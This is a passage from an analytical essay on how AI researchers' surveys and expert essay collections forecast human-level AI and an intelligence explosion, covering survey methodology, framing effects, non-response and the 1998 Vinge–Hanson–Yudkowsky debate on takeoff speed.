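| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The survey team published that round only in September 2026, when the answers were about 21 months old. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 of the replies, after removing people it had invited by mistake.

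The forecast date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier after that. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years by the end of 2024.

The researchers' forecasts for particular achievements changed much less. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared forecasts for 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The expected date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 moving later. This may be because most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, which left less room for their dates to move. Or the excitement of 2023 may have affected forecasts for the distant goal more than forecasts for the steps towards it.

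### From three answers to a date

The years in the table are not any one respondent's answers. Grace and colleagues collect three probabilities from each respondent, each matched with a number of years. Half the respondents receive probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent and fill in the years, while the other half receive the years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead in the HLMI question) and fill in the probabilities.

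The team then fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100 per cent. One number sets the curve's shape and another sets how far it stretches in time.

Suppose a respondent called Anna gives HLMI a 10 per cent chance within 10 years, 50 per cent within 30 and 90 per cent within 70. A gamma curve with shape 2 and a scale of 18 years suits her well:

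P(t) = 1 − (1 + t/18) · e^(−t/18)

This gives 10.7, 49.6 and 90.0 per cent at 10, 30 and 70 years, very close to what she wrote. It also gives probabilities she didn't state, such as about 30 per cent within 20 years.

Ben expects HLMI much sooner. He gives it a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 2 years, 50 per cent within 6 and 90 per cent within 14. The same formula fits his answers with 3.6 in place of 18.

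To combine the two forecasts, the team would average Ben's and Anna's probabilities for each year. After a little over 12 years, Ben's probability is 85 per cent and Anna's is 15 per cent, so the joint forecast is 50 per cent. That is earlier than the midpoint between their own even-chance dates, which is 18 years, because Ben's probability is already high enough by year 12 to offset Anna's low one.

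The real survey does this with far more people (1,714 for HLMI in 2023). So "2047" means that the average of the fitted probabilities reached 50 per cent in that year. It doesn't mean that half the researchers expected HLMI before 2047, though people often report it that way.

The choice of curve also affects the results. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100 per cent, so the method can't properly represent someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that HLMI will never happen. When people answered "never" instead of giving a number of years, the team entered 100 million years, and it found that other very large numbers gave the same results. Someone who gives 5, 10 and 20 per cent for the three fixed years hasn't said when the probability would reach 50 per cent, so that date comes entirely from the curve. The analysis involves enough choices that Adamczewski (2024) devoted a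 whole report to it, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

Some participants also struggled with the format, although they were AI researchers and most presumably use probabilities at work. In 2023, 196 of them gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because an event that has happened by one year has also happened by every later year. The team removed those answers. Other participants wrote a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, and the team converted those answers.

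### Asking for a year or for a probability

A computer randomly assigned participants to one of the two forms, so the two groups should have held similar opinions. In 2023, the group that filled in years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, or by 2040, while the group that filled in probabilities gave it an even chance within 34 years, or by 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight.

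Grace and colleagues had consistently found the same effect in earlier rounds. In a separate survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, machine-learning researchers gave timelines 57 per cent shorter when the question fixed the probabilities than when it fixed the years.

Nobody has established why this happens. One possible reason is that naming the year in which HLMI becomes 90 per cent likely requires people to imagine it arriving, whereas someone who sees "10 years" can put a low number, move on to "20 years", and may then stay low to be consistent. The fixed years might also work as hints. From a list that ends at 40 years, an undecided person could infer that 40 years is a long time for this, or that the organisers consider it a reasonable horizon.

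Grace and colleagues say they don't know which form is more accurate. The 17-year difference between the forms is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 that attracted so much attention. The shift is still informative, because the team used the same mix of forms in both rounds. Even the half of the 2023 group whose form produced later dates forecast 34 years, which is sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

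Wording can have much larger effects on small probabilities. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X" gave estimates that were lower by a factor of nearly a million. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that as far as she knows this effect has been seen only once, and that even if it is common, the lower answers may not be better. She also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI, and had presumably come across other unlikely dangers, gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than other researchers' estimates.

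### Every task, or every occupation?

The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is harder to justify. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. Yet the results of every survey round put full automation later, by 104 years in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in December 2024.

The team sent the two questions to different AI researchers, so no individual necessarily contradicted herself. In 2023, 774 participants answered the question about occupations. But the team chose the groups at random, so their dates for nearly the same event shouldn't be decades apart.

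Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising. They suggest several possible causes without claiming to know the answer, and Portfolio reports that they were still unsure after the latest round.

One possible reason for the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Participants asked about occupations could allow for wars and other disasters. The published figures allow a rough test. In 2023 the forecast for HLMI was 10 per cent by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047, so it was probably around 30 per cent by 2037. The forecast for full automation by 2037 was only 10 per cent. If fear of disruption explained the whole difference, and a disruption would rule out automation by then, participants would have to see about a two-in-three chance of a major disruption within 14 years,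 because 30 per cent times one-third is 10 per cent. Very few people are that pessimistic about science, so this can be only a small part of the explanation.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, participants had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science, so evidently many participants thought work like their own would be especially hard to automate. They may have given a later date because they had just thought of the hardest job to automate, whereas someone else might only have read the words "every task".

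If so, it isn't obvious which group gave the better forecast. The phrase "every task" makes it easy to forget the awkward ones, so the people who had thought about surgeons and salespeople had done more of the necessary thinking. But they may also have fixated on a few hard cases and treated present obstacles as permanent.

Participants may also have read the questions differently. "Task" might have suggested desk work and "occupation" manual work, even though the definition of HLMI covers both. Some people may have given the date when firms would replace their workers, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues give a similar explanation, attributing the gap to deployment. This could well describe what participants had in mind, but it would mean that they answered a different question from the one they were asked.

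The best defence of the gap is that an occupation involves more than the sum of its tasks, but this might justify a gap of several years, perhaps even ten or fifteen, and hardly one of 69. A machine might write contracts and argue points of law better than any lawyer, but still be unable to look after a difficult client for three years. A careful respondent could say that such machines count as HLMI but don't amount to full automation. However, human workers also decide what to do next and keep a client's trust, so it's hard to see why "every task" would leave these out.

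So the two answers are mostly inconsistent, and are better used as a measure of how loosely researchers hold these dates. Someone who quotes only 2042 or only 2098 from the latest round has chosen one wording of the question over the other.

In a similar comparison within the 2023 round, participants expected HLMI in 24 years but gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics only after 27 years. These answers may be consistent despite appearances, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that has defeated all of them.

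### Questions about an intelligence explosion

Because HLMI could arrive without an intelligence explosion, Grace and colleagues also asked about one directly. They presented the argument that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", better AI will speed up technology in general, including AI itself. Under this argument, the loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times faster) in less than five years. They then asked, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

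They also asked about the years after HLMI. One question was how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, and another was how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions. The median answers were as follows.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
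| Explosive progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than people within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Between 200 and 400 people answered each question in each round. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant didn't expect a rapid acceleration but gave it a substantial chance.

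People found the argument about as likely right as wrong, yet gave explosive progress within two years only a 20 per cent chance. These answers can be consistent, because the argument covers nearly five years and is only about what the loop *could* do. A researcher might agree that it could cause explosive progress and still expect slow experiments, shortages of chips or new laws to prevent it. The word "could" also means that even someone who knew the future couldn't answer the question. If progress merely doubled, they would still have to decide whether the argument had been "broadly correct".

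The questions about 2 and 30 years are more useful for forecasting. Someone who accepted both the 2023 survey's 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 and the median answers to these questions could multiply the probabilities. That gives a 10 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.2) that HLMI arrives by 2047 and explosive progress follows within two years, and a 40 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.8) that it follows within 30 years. These figures are rough because they combine answers from different people to differently worded questions. Still, AI researchers in 2023 seem to have taken an explosion seriously and mostly expected it to take decades, if it came at all.

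The answers in this table barely changed in seven years, while the date for HLMI moved by 14 years. Perhaps the researchers had a settled view of what would follow HLMI and changed their minds only about when it would arrive. Or 20 and 80 per cent may just be what people write when they mean "unlikely" and "likely".

### Other groups give other dates

In the same winter as the latest AI Impacts survey, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey that used nearly the same definition of HLMI. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes what is apparently the same group. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90 per cent expected it by 2040. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave an even chance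 of HLMI by 2042.

The wording can't explain much of that difference, but the people surveyed were also different. About three-quarters of the AI Digest group said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Epoch AI, simplifying somewhat, calls them junior AI professionals and says their outlook is fairly common among people who work on AI safety. Such people are also more likely to hear about a forecasting survey and take the time to complete it. Newcomers may see a change that more experienced researchers miss, or they may have joined the field because they already expected HLMI soon.

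In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from its standing panel of experts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts gave a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

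The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. With that chance included, the probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The overall probability reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 per cent (since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), some years after 2050. That later date is the one comparable to the even-chance dates from AI Impacts, though those assume that science continues undisturbed.

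That makes the panel more cautious than the AI Impacts respondents, even though its target should be easier to reach. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. HLMI covers every task, including plumbing and surgery, and must also be cheaper than human workers. The panel also answered a year and a half later, after a lot more progress in AI. Its members may be more sceptical, or the requirement for agreement among experts may add years to the date. It is hard to separate these two effects using the published medians.

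Sarma and colleagues report that the panel's median expert expects AI to be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the century". According to Portfolio, the experts also expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expects 10 per cent. But the median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

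Metaculus has the earliest dates. On 26 July 2026, its question list showed August 2028 for the "weakly general AI" checklist and October 2032 for the harder checklist, which includes the model Ferrari. Nearly two thousand people had entered forecasts on each. Completing either checklist is far easier than doing every human task, so someone could expect a system to finish the harder one in 2032 and still agree with the panel about 2050.

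A small survey from October 2026 gives the most recent picture. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes how the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. The answers were spread widely:

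- 22.3 per cent thought that AGI already exists.
- 24.3 per cent expected it within two years.
- 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five years.
- 3.9 per cent thought it impossible.

The middle answer is therefore "three to five years", or about 2029 to 2031. The group of 103 was small and included people who had only contributed to preprints (papers that no journal has yet reviewed), so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the true share who think AGI already exists is probably not close to zero. The usual survey questions ask how many years remain, which gives these people no good way to answer.

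Cybernews also asked about AI that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. This is closer to Good's idea. About 26 per cent of the researchers said that this ability already exists, 21 per cent expected it within two years, and 35 per cent expected it to take between three and 25 years. They may well have been looking at the same systems, so some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as "little human involvement".

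### Who doesn't answer

Most people invited to take these surveys don't reply, including 85 per cent of those the AI Impacts team reached at 18,459 working addresses in 2023. This could matter a great deal if their views differ from those of the people who did reply. Participants gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2047. If everyone else would have said 30 per cent on average, the figure for the whole field would be 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 30, or 33 per cent.

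A commenter, lilly, raised this problem in the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). She suspected that many AI researchers aren't very worried about the risks of AI, and that these researchers were less likely to open the survey and would have answered it differently. She didn't accept the defence that low response rates are normal for expert surveys, because this survey's subject was so loaded.

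Grace answers these objections in detail. The team wrote to every author it could find, offered $50, sent several reminders and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Among people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95 per cent reached the final page, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. People who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else, 5 per cent. The response rate of 15 per cent was also higher than the 4 per cent in a larger survey of AI researchers.

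This is a good answer to the charge that worried people pushed up the risk estimates, but it is less useful for judging the dates. Someone who considers HLMI a fantasy may delete an email about the future of AI progress without suspecting that it concerns extinction. Sarma and colleagues mention a related worry, that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Such researchers would tend to give early dates.

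The biases that the team could measure are modest, and some of them push the survey's dates later. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, but were only 84 per cent as likely as the average researcher to take part. Correcting for this would make the date slightly earlier. Women took part at about 66 per cent of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted, so their lower participation can't change the totals by much.

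In 2024 the team asked people who had declined to take the survey to explain why. Only twelve out of many thousands did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they expected such research to lead to campaigns to slow AI progress and to attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems", and that they wanted to prevent this.

According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies. The team finds people through their published papers, and those companies have been publishing less at these venues, so reminder emails can't fix the problem. These researchers see new systems first, so including more of them would make the survey better informed about current technology. It would not necessarily make the survey more impartial, because they also have money and reputations at stake.

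### What a single year leaves out

A larger survey gives a more precise average, but doesn't make the respondents agree more. The margin of error around the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this is only because more people answered. The respondents' individual forecast curves still ran from a few years to far beyond the end of the century.

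The researchers are partly aware of how much they disagree. When the team asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 46 per cent said "a moderate amount" and 10 per cent said "a lot". The other 44 per cent said "not much", which is a high share given how widely the field's answers vary, so some of them probably assume that their colleagues think as they do.

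When opinions are this scattered, the central date may not match anyone's own forecast. Anna and Ben's joint forecast gave an even chance of HLMI within about 12 years, but Ben thinks it will almost certainly have arrived by then and Anna thinks it almost certainly won't have. A government that prepared for year 12 would be late if Ben is right and probably much too early if Anna is.

For many decisions the early end of the forecast matters more than the middle, just as people insure a house against a fire they don't expect. In the 2023 round the researchers as a group gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 and full automation of labour a 10 per cent chance by 2037. The two wordings therefore produce dates ten years apart at 10 per cent, compared with 69 years apart at 50 per cent. These surveys are more consistent about how soon such machines might arrive than about when they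 probably will.

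## What does a collection of expert essays show that a survey cannot?

Two researchers in the AI Impacts surveys might both put the chance of explosive progress soon after HLMI at 20 per cent, one because she thinks each discovery makes the next harder to find, and the other because he expects governments to step in. The survey records the same number for both, but different evidence would change each one's mind.

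Editors of essay collections ask experts for the reasons behind their views. They invite people from different fields, with different opinions, to answer the same question or comment on the same text in their own words. Some also print replies.

### One text or one question

Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity range so widely that they rarely examine any one point closely. So in 1998 he asked everyone to comment on one version of the idea, Vinge's. He invited 34 people to write up to 1,500 words each, according to *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen people, including Hanson, wrote comments, and Vinge answered them one by one. The contributors and anyone else interested then argued for two weeks on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group that hoped to overcome human limits through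 technology.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* later did something similar with a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers. His subject was fairly definite, an intelligence explosion that ends far above the human level. The paper drew 26 contributions. Chalmers writes in *The Singularity* that some engaged with it in detail and others took the subject in other directions. His reply deals mainly with the first group.

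Bostrom numbered his claims, which made it easier for critics to stay on the subject. In the journal *Futures* he argued that (1) machines have a substantial probability of outsmarting humans within 50 years, (2) this would have immense consequences, and (3) people should therefore take the prospect seriously. One of the five commentators who responded, Ellen Jenkins, had objections but agreed with claim 3, and Bostrom could point this out in a single sentence in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*.

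In the book *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), critics respond to many texts instead of one. Its contents page, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists 19 chapters after the overview, 17 of them with responses from critics. For example, Vinge and Kurzweil each respond to Theodore Modis's chapter "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", and Hanson responds to a chapter that presents the evidence for an intelligence explosion. The contents page lists no replies to the critics from the chapters' authors.

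For its special report of June 2008, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum sought writers who, with a few exceptions, were not on record as either embracing or rejecting the singularity, according to its editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*. They included neuroscientists, a roboticist, a philosopher and a nanotechnology researcher. The report also contained what was really a very small survey, in which the magazine asked ten well-known technologists whether a singularity would occur. Only three of them expected one within 70 years, according to *The Singularity* (2008), a post on the blog Science Fiction Biology.

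The website Edge gave its contributors the most freedom with its 2015 question, "What do you think about machines that think?" Noga Arikha (2015), in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, replied that human thinking depends on bodies and emotions, which she doubted anyone could replicate. Two psychologists discussed whether machines that can read each other's contents would share a single self. The physicist Freeman Dyson replied in three sentences that he thought such machines were unlikely in the foreseeable future, which made the question irrelevant, and that if he was wrong, his thoughts about it were irrelevant too. Of the first seven answers, only Dyson's and one by the founders of DeepMind mention timing. The Pew Research Center and Elon University have gathered large numbers of short answers in a similar way.

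### Five writers and four questions

The 1998 collection is the easiest to analyse because its contributors were all responding to Vinge, and his replies survive. The table below covers five of them: Bostrom, Hanson, the philosopher Max More, the science-fiction writer David Brin, and Alexander Chislenko, who was modelling economies of independent software agents. They weren't asked these four questions, so filling in the table takes some interpretation.

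| | Will human-level AI come? | Does superintelligence follow quickly? | Is the change sudden? | Can people know what follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Probably, perhaps within a few years of adequate hardware | Doesn't treat this as a separate step | It could be | Yes, in part |
| Hanson | Probably within a century, at least as uploaded human minds | No, because improvements get harder to find | No, though there may be spurts of growth | Yes, in part |
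| More | Certainly, at some point | Doubtful; it might take years, decades or even centuries | No | No clear answer |
| Chislenko | Uncertain, because faster hardware isn't enough | No clear answer | No single moment, but periods of ever faster growth | Most people can't predict even now; large research groups might |
| Brin | No clear answer, though he thinks a singularity very likely | No clear answer | No clear answer | In part |

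Five of the twenty cells contain no clear answer, even though everyone was commenting on the same idea. A survey would have done better here because researchers can use it to ask everyone every question.

The essays show how different the reasons behind similar answers can be. Brin believed strongly in a coming singularity, partly because he found the alternative "simply too awful to accept". He thought humanity needed to grow wiser quickly to survive the spread of weapons of mass destruction. That is a poor reason to expect a singularity, even if it is a good reason to hope for one. A survey would have recorded his answer as a high probability and counted it the same as anyone else's.

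Chislenko was doubtful because of how people choose which trends to follow. People first plotted population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and finally computer speed. He thought each measure attracted the most attention just before it peaked, because that was when it was growing most impressively. He and his son had once jokingly calculated when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

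Vinge conceded the general point but thought computing was a special case, because powerful hardware is plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence. Chislenko had already questioned that connection. If people could model a small insect's intelligence in 1998, he wrote, then a million times more memory and speed would only let them model many insects very fast, and they would still have to find better ways to design minds.

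### Disagreements about words

The argument over what people can know about the future was mostly about the word "unknowable". Vinge had written that things after the singularity would be "completely unknowable", and had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, while humans can. He added that groups of humans already understand systems too complicated for any one person.

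Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still went against it, but he settled for the milder claim that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Hanson found it hard to object to that, and said the central issue was now timing. Most people, he said, would accept that superhuman AI might transform the world at some point in the next billion years, whereas Vinge expected it to happen within a few decades and to take only a few years.

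A collection of essays produces no statistics, but it can clarify what people disagree about. Two people seemed to disagree about whether the future is knowable, and after one exchange they could see that they mostly disagreed about speed.

The term "human-level AI" caused a less obvious confusion. More was sure that people would build it, but doubted that vastly superior minds would quickly follow. He pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't yet made anyone much smarter. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. He answered in part that a machine with every human ability would also keep the advantages of a machine, so it would already be well beyond human. As an example, he imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov joined to the computer Deep Blue. Kasparov could wonder how to get his queen to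 a certain square, and Deep Blue would check a million moves in a fraction of a second.

More pictured something like a very fast person, while Yudkowsky pictured a machine that would count as superhuman from its first day. HLMI, which has to beat people at every task, is closer to Yudkowsky's machine.

People also differed over how fast a singularity has to be. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney suggested that progress might depend on the total brainpower of people and computers together. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument and estimated that the economy might then double about every two years. He wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario, but many people would call it a singularity. Doubling every two years means growth of about 41 per cent a year, compared with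 about 3 per cent today.

### Do the easy improvements run out?

The dispute about speed is about facts, and Hanson's comment makes the clearest sceptical argument. He started from a story that many people find convincing, in which an engineered mind makes itself 1 per cent smarter, which helps it make the next 1 per cent improvement a little sooner, and so on.

Suppose that the first improvement takes a year and that every later one is equally hard. The second then takes 1/1.01 years, the third 1/1.01² years, and the total time is

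1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 years

The first hundred improvements take about 64 years and make the mind 2.7 times as productive. The infinitely many that follow all happen in the remaining 37 years. This is an explosion in the strict mathematical sense, and it does not assume any brilliant discoveries.

The argument assumes that each improvement is equally hard, and Hanson thought this was wrong. A sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first. If each one is 1 per cent harder than the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence and every improvement takes a year. If each one is 2 per cent harder, the hundredth improvement takes more than two and a half years. The conclusion therefore depends on a difference of one or two percentage points that nobody has measured.

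Hanson had several examples of difficulty catching up with ability:

- Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually declines.
- Factory workers become more productive with practice, but their improvement slows down.
- Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but they rose steadily and didn't accelerate.
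- Computers made chip engineers far more capable, yet chips kept improving at about the same rate because the design work got harder too.

Hanson also made a more general economic argument. If everyone suddenly thought twice as fast, many things would become cheaper to produce and world output would jump, but it wouldn't necessarily grow faster from then on. He accepted that larger economies may grow faster, but said this had been true for thousands of years and was already part of the historical trend.

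Yudkowsky had offered a much faster version of the story. If computers as capable as human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, the faster ones will need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The total is four years, after which speed is infinite. Hanson replied that this assumes progress is proportional to the amount of thought devoted to it, which doesn't fit history, because the number of people working on computer hardware had grown enormously in the previous half-century and the doubling time hadn't shrunk to match. He asked whether anyone had figures on this, but nobody supplied any in the posts that the organisers selected.

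Yudkowsky answered that the scenario was an illustration and didn't describe a plausible future. Among other things, it left out improvements in the quality of thought. His serious argument, in *Singularity Analysis*, was that a program that becomes more intelligent can rewrite its own code to be more efficient. This gives it more intelligence from the same hardware, which allows another rewrite. Whether this continues depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before.

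He gave no numbers, but a simple example illustrates his point. If the first gain is worth 1 point and each later gain is half as large as the previous one, the total approaches 2 points and the program stalls. If each gain is nine-tenths as large as the previous one, the total approaches 10 points. If each gain is at least as large as the previous one, the total grows without limit.

Yudkowsky expected programs to stall at first because they could only tune the parts they already had. EURISKO, an earlier AI program, had stalled because it couldn't program itself to work in new subjects. He guessed that a program that understood its own overall design could invent new abilities, and would then pass the human level without stopping. But he conceded at least twice that More "could be right". All humans have roughly similar intelligence, which might mean there is a natural barrier at about that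 level.

Most of Hanson's examples are weak evidence about such a program. Students and factory workers get better at using their brains, but they can't redesign them, and as Yudkowsky pointed out, people don't control the process that wires their brains. Chips are a much better example. Damien Sullivan, another contributor, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. This loop had produced steady exponential growth for decades, and Sullivan saw no reason for it to become explosive.

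But people were still part of that loop. If engineers do half the work of designing a chip and computers do the other half, infinitely fast computers would only halve the time. Because people remained the bottleneck throughout the history of chips, that history is less informative about what happens once they no longer are.

Hanson showed that the explosion doesn't follow automatically, and Yudkowsky showed that past human progress can't rule it out. Both arguments depend on the condition Good left out, that gains in ability outpace the rising difficulty of further gains. They don't have to outpace it by much, because in the growth models Sandberg reviewed, even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and in person in 2011.

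Survey answers from the two men would show only that one gave a low probability and the other a high one. Their essays show which quantity they disagree about, and someone could in principle measure it once AI systems do research on their own.

### Who gets into the collection

Essay collections are a poor guide to how many experts hold each view, because editors choose whom to invite and many of those invited decline. Hanson invited I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Dyson, and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, among others, but none of these five wrote a comment. His response rate of 38 per cent was much higher than that of any AI Impacts survey, but he had only thirteen contributors, so two more economists could have changed the balance of the collection.

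Vinge found Hanson's contributors unusual because they mostly accepted that human-level AI was possible and objected instead to his claim about unknowability. In his experience, people most often doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. He felt that this more common doubt had been neglected, so he wrote a scenario for it. In the scenario it is 2050, human-level AI has never arrived, and analysts explain that this was obvious all along. He imagined them citing a law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that going from ten times the power to a hundred times would help no more than going from one to ten.

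Later editors can narrow the selection further. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints comments by eight of the thirteen contributors but omits Yudkowsky's, which presented the singularity as certain and unavoidable. Someone who read only the reprint would get a more sceptical impression than the original readers did.

The collections also share contributors. Vinge and Hanson both wrote for the 1998 collection, the 2008 magazine issue and the 2012 book, in which Vinge wrote three of the replies and Hanson two. The three collections are therefore not independent samples of expert opinion.

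IEEE Spectrum preferred people who hadn't taken sides, which reduces one kind of bias. But people who have studied a question for years have usually reached some conclusion, so this preference also tends to exclude those who know the arguments best. *Singularity Hypotheses* includes committed people on both sides and lets them criticise each other, which seems better to me than looking for neutral ones.

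### Essays without numbers

Few essayists give probabilities. During the 1998 discussion, Vinge ranked his scenarios by likelihood. The most likely was a very hard takeoff from a network of many small processors, and the second was no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage complexity. Two gentler routes tied for third, one in which people amplify their own intelligence and one in which society gradually merges with its machines.

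Vinge's ranking is more than most contributors offered, but it fits very different beliefs. He might have been confident of a singularity, giving the hard takeoff 80 per cent and the failure of software 10 per cent, or he might have thought that things could easily go either way, giving them 30 and 25.

Expressions of time can be just as vague. In their answer for Edge, DeepMind's founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) denied that human-level AI was just around the corner and said the remaining problems would "take a generation of talented researchers". That could mean twenty years or thirty-five, or it could describe the people needed rather than the time. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, readers will disagree about whether the founders were too cautious or about right.

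A few writers make predictions that depend on conditions nobody will ever meet. Yudkowsky claimed in 1998 that, given as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a superhuman scientific intelligence within five years. He never got such a project, so we can't tell whether he was right.

Mitchell Porter, a contributor who liked to compare scenarios systematically, made fun of all this in the last of the selected posts. He said he had listed the possibilities, flipped a coin, and so discovered what would happen at the singularity.

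### What the editor thinks

Editors influence the result through their own views as well as their choice of contributors. Hanson organised the 1998 discussion and was also one of Vinge's main critics. In *Singularity discussion has begun* (Hanson, 1998), he promised to make clear in each message which role he was speaking in.

IEEE Spectrum's editorial, which came before the essays, was much more forceful. It said "we all know" that Kurzweil is wrong to expect some people now alive to live indefinitely. It accused believers of specious reasoning and of choosing dates for the singularity early enough to save themselves from death.

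The editorial may well be right about Kurzweil's hopes for immortality, but it mistakenly treats the conscious machine as central to every version of the singularity, and several invited writers duly discussed consciousness and the brain. Good's argument only requires a machine that can design better machines, whether or not it has any experiences. A reader could finish those essays convinced that scientists know almost nothing about how brains produce consciousness, yet have learned very little about whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

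### Why Hanson's plan failed

Hanson tried to prevent this kind of drift by asking everyone to discuss Vinge's idea, but halfway through he complained that many people preferred to talk about their own concept of the singularity. When he explained that he had asked about Vinge's idea to avoid a subject that becomes "all things to all people", Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about "Earth's Singularity". Yudkowsky thought Vinge had noticed the singularity rather than invented it, so they had no reason to discuss only Vinge's opinions.

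Vinge then reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues and that it would make progress harder to understand. Neither claim is about how fast the change will be. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed Vinge had a specific concept and a specific analysis behind it, but he now thought Vinge just meant that big changes would come once there were superhumans. Vinge had dramatic opinions about dates and speed, but Hanson found him unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

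In a message that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky had already said that a debate needs "a specific model using challengeable assumptions", and that Vinge's idea, although correct, was too abstract to debate. Hanson had asked everyone to discuss Vinge, but they also needed to discuss the same claims.

### A better set of instructions

An editor who wanted to avoid these problems could ask every contributor to fill in a short form before writing freely. The form would define the singularity and break the argument for it into steps, and contributors would give a probability for each step. For example:

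1. What is the chance that, by 2045, AI systems can do all the work of a research laboratory without human help?
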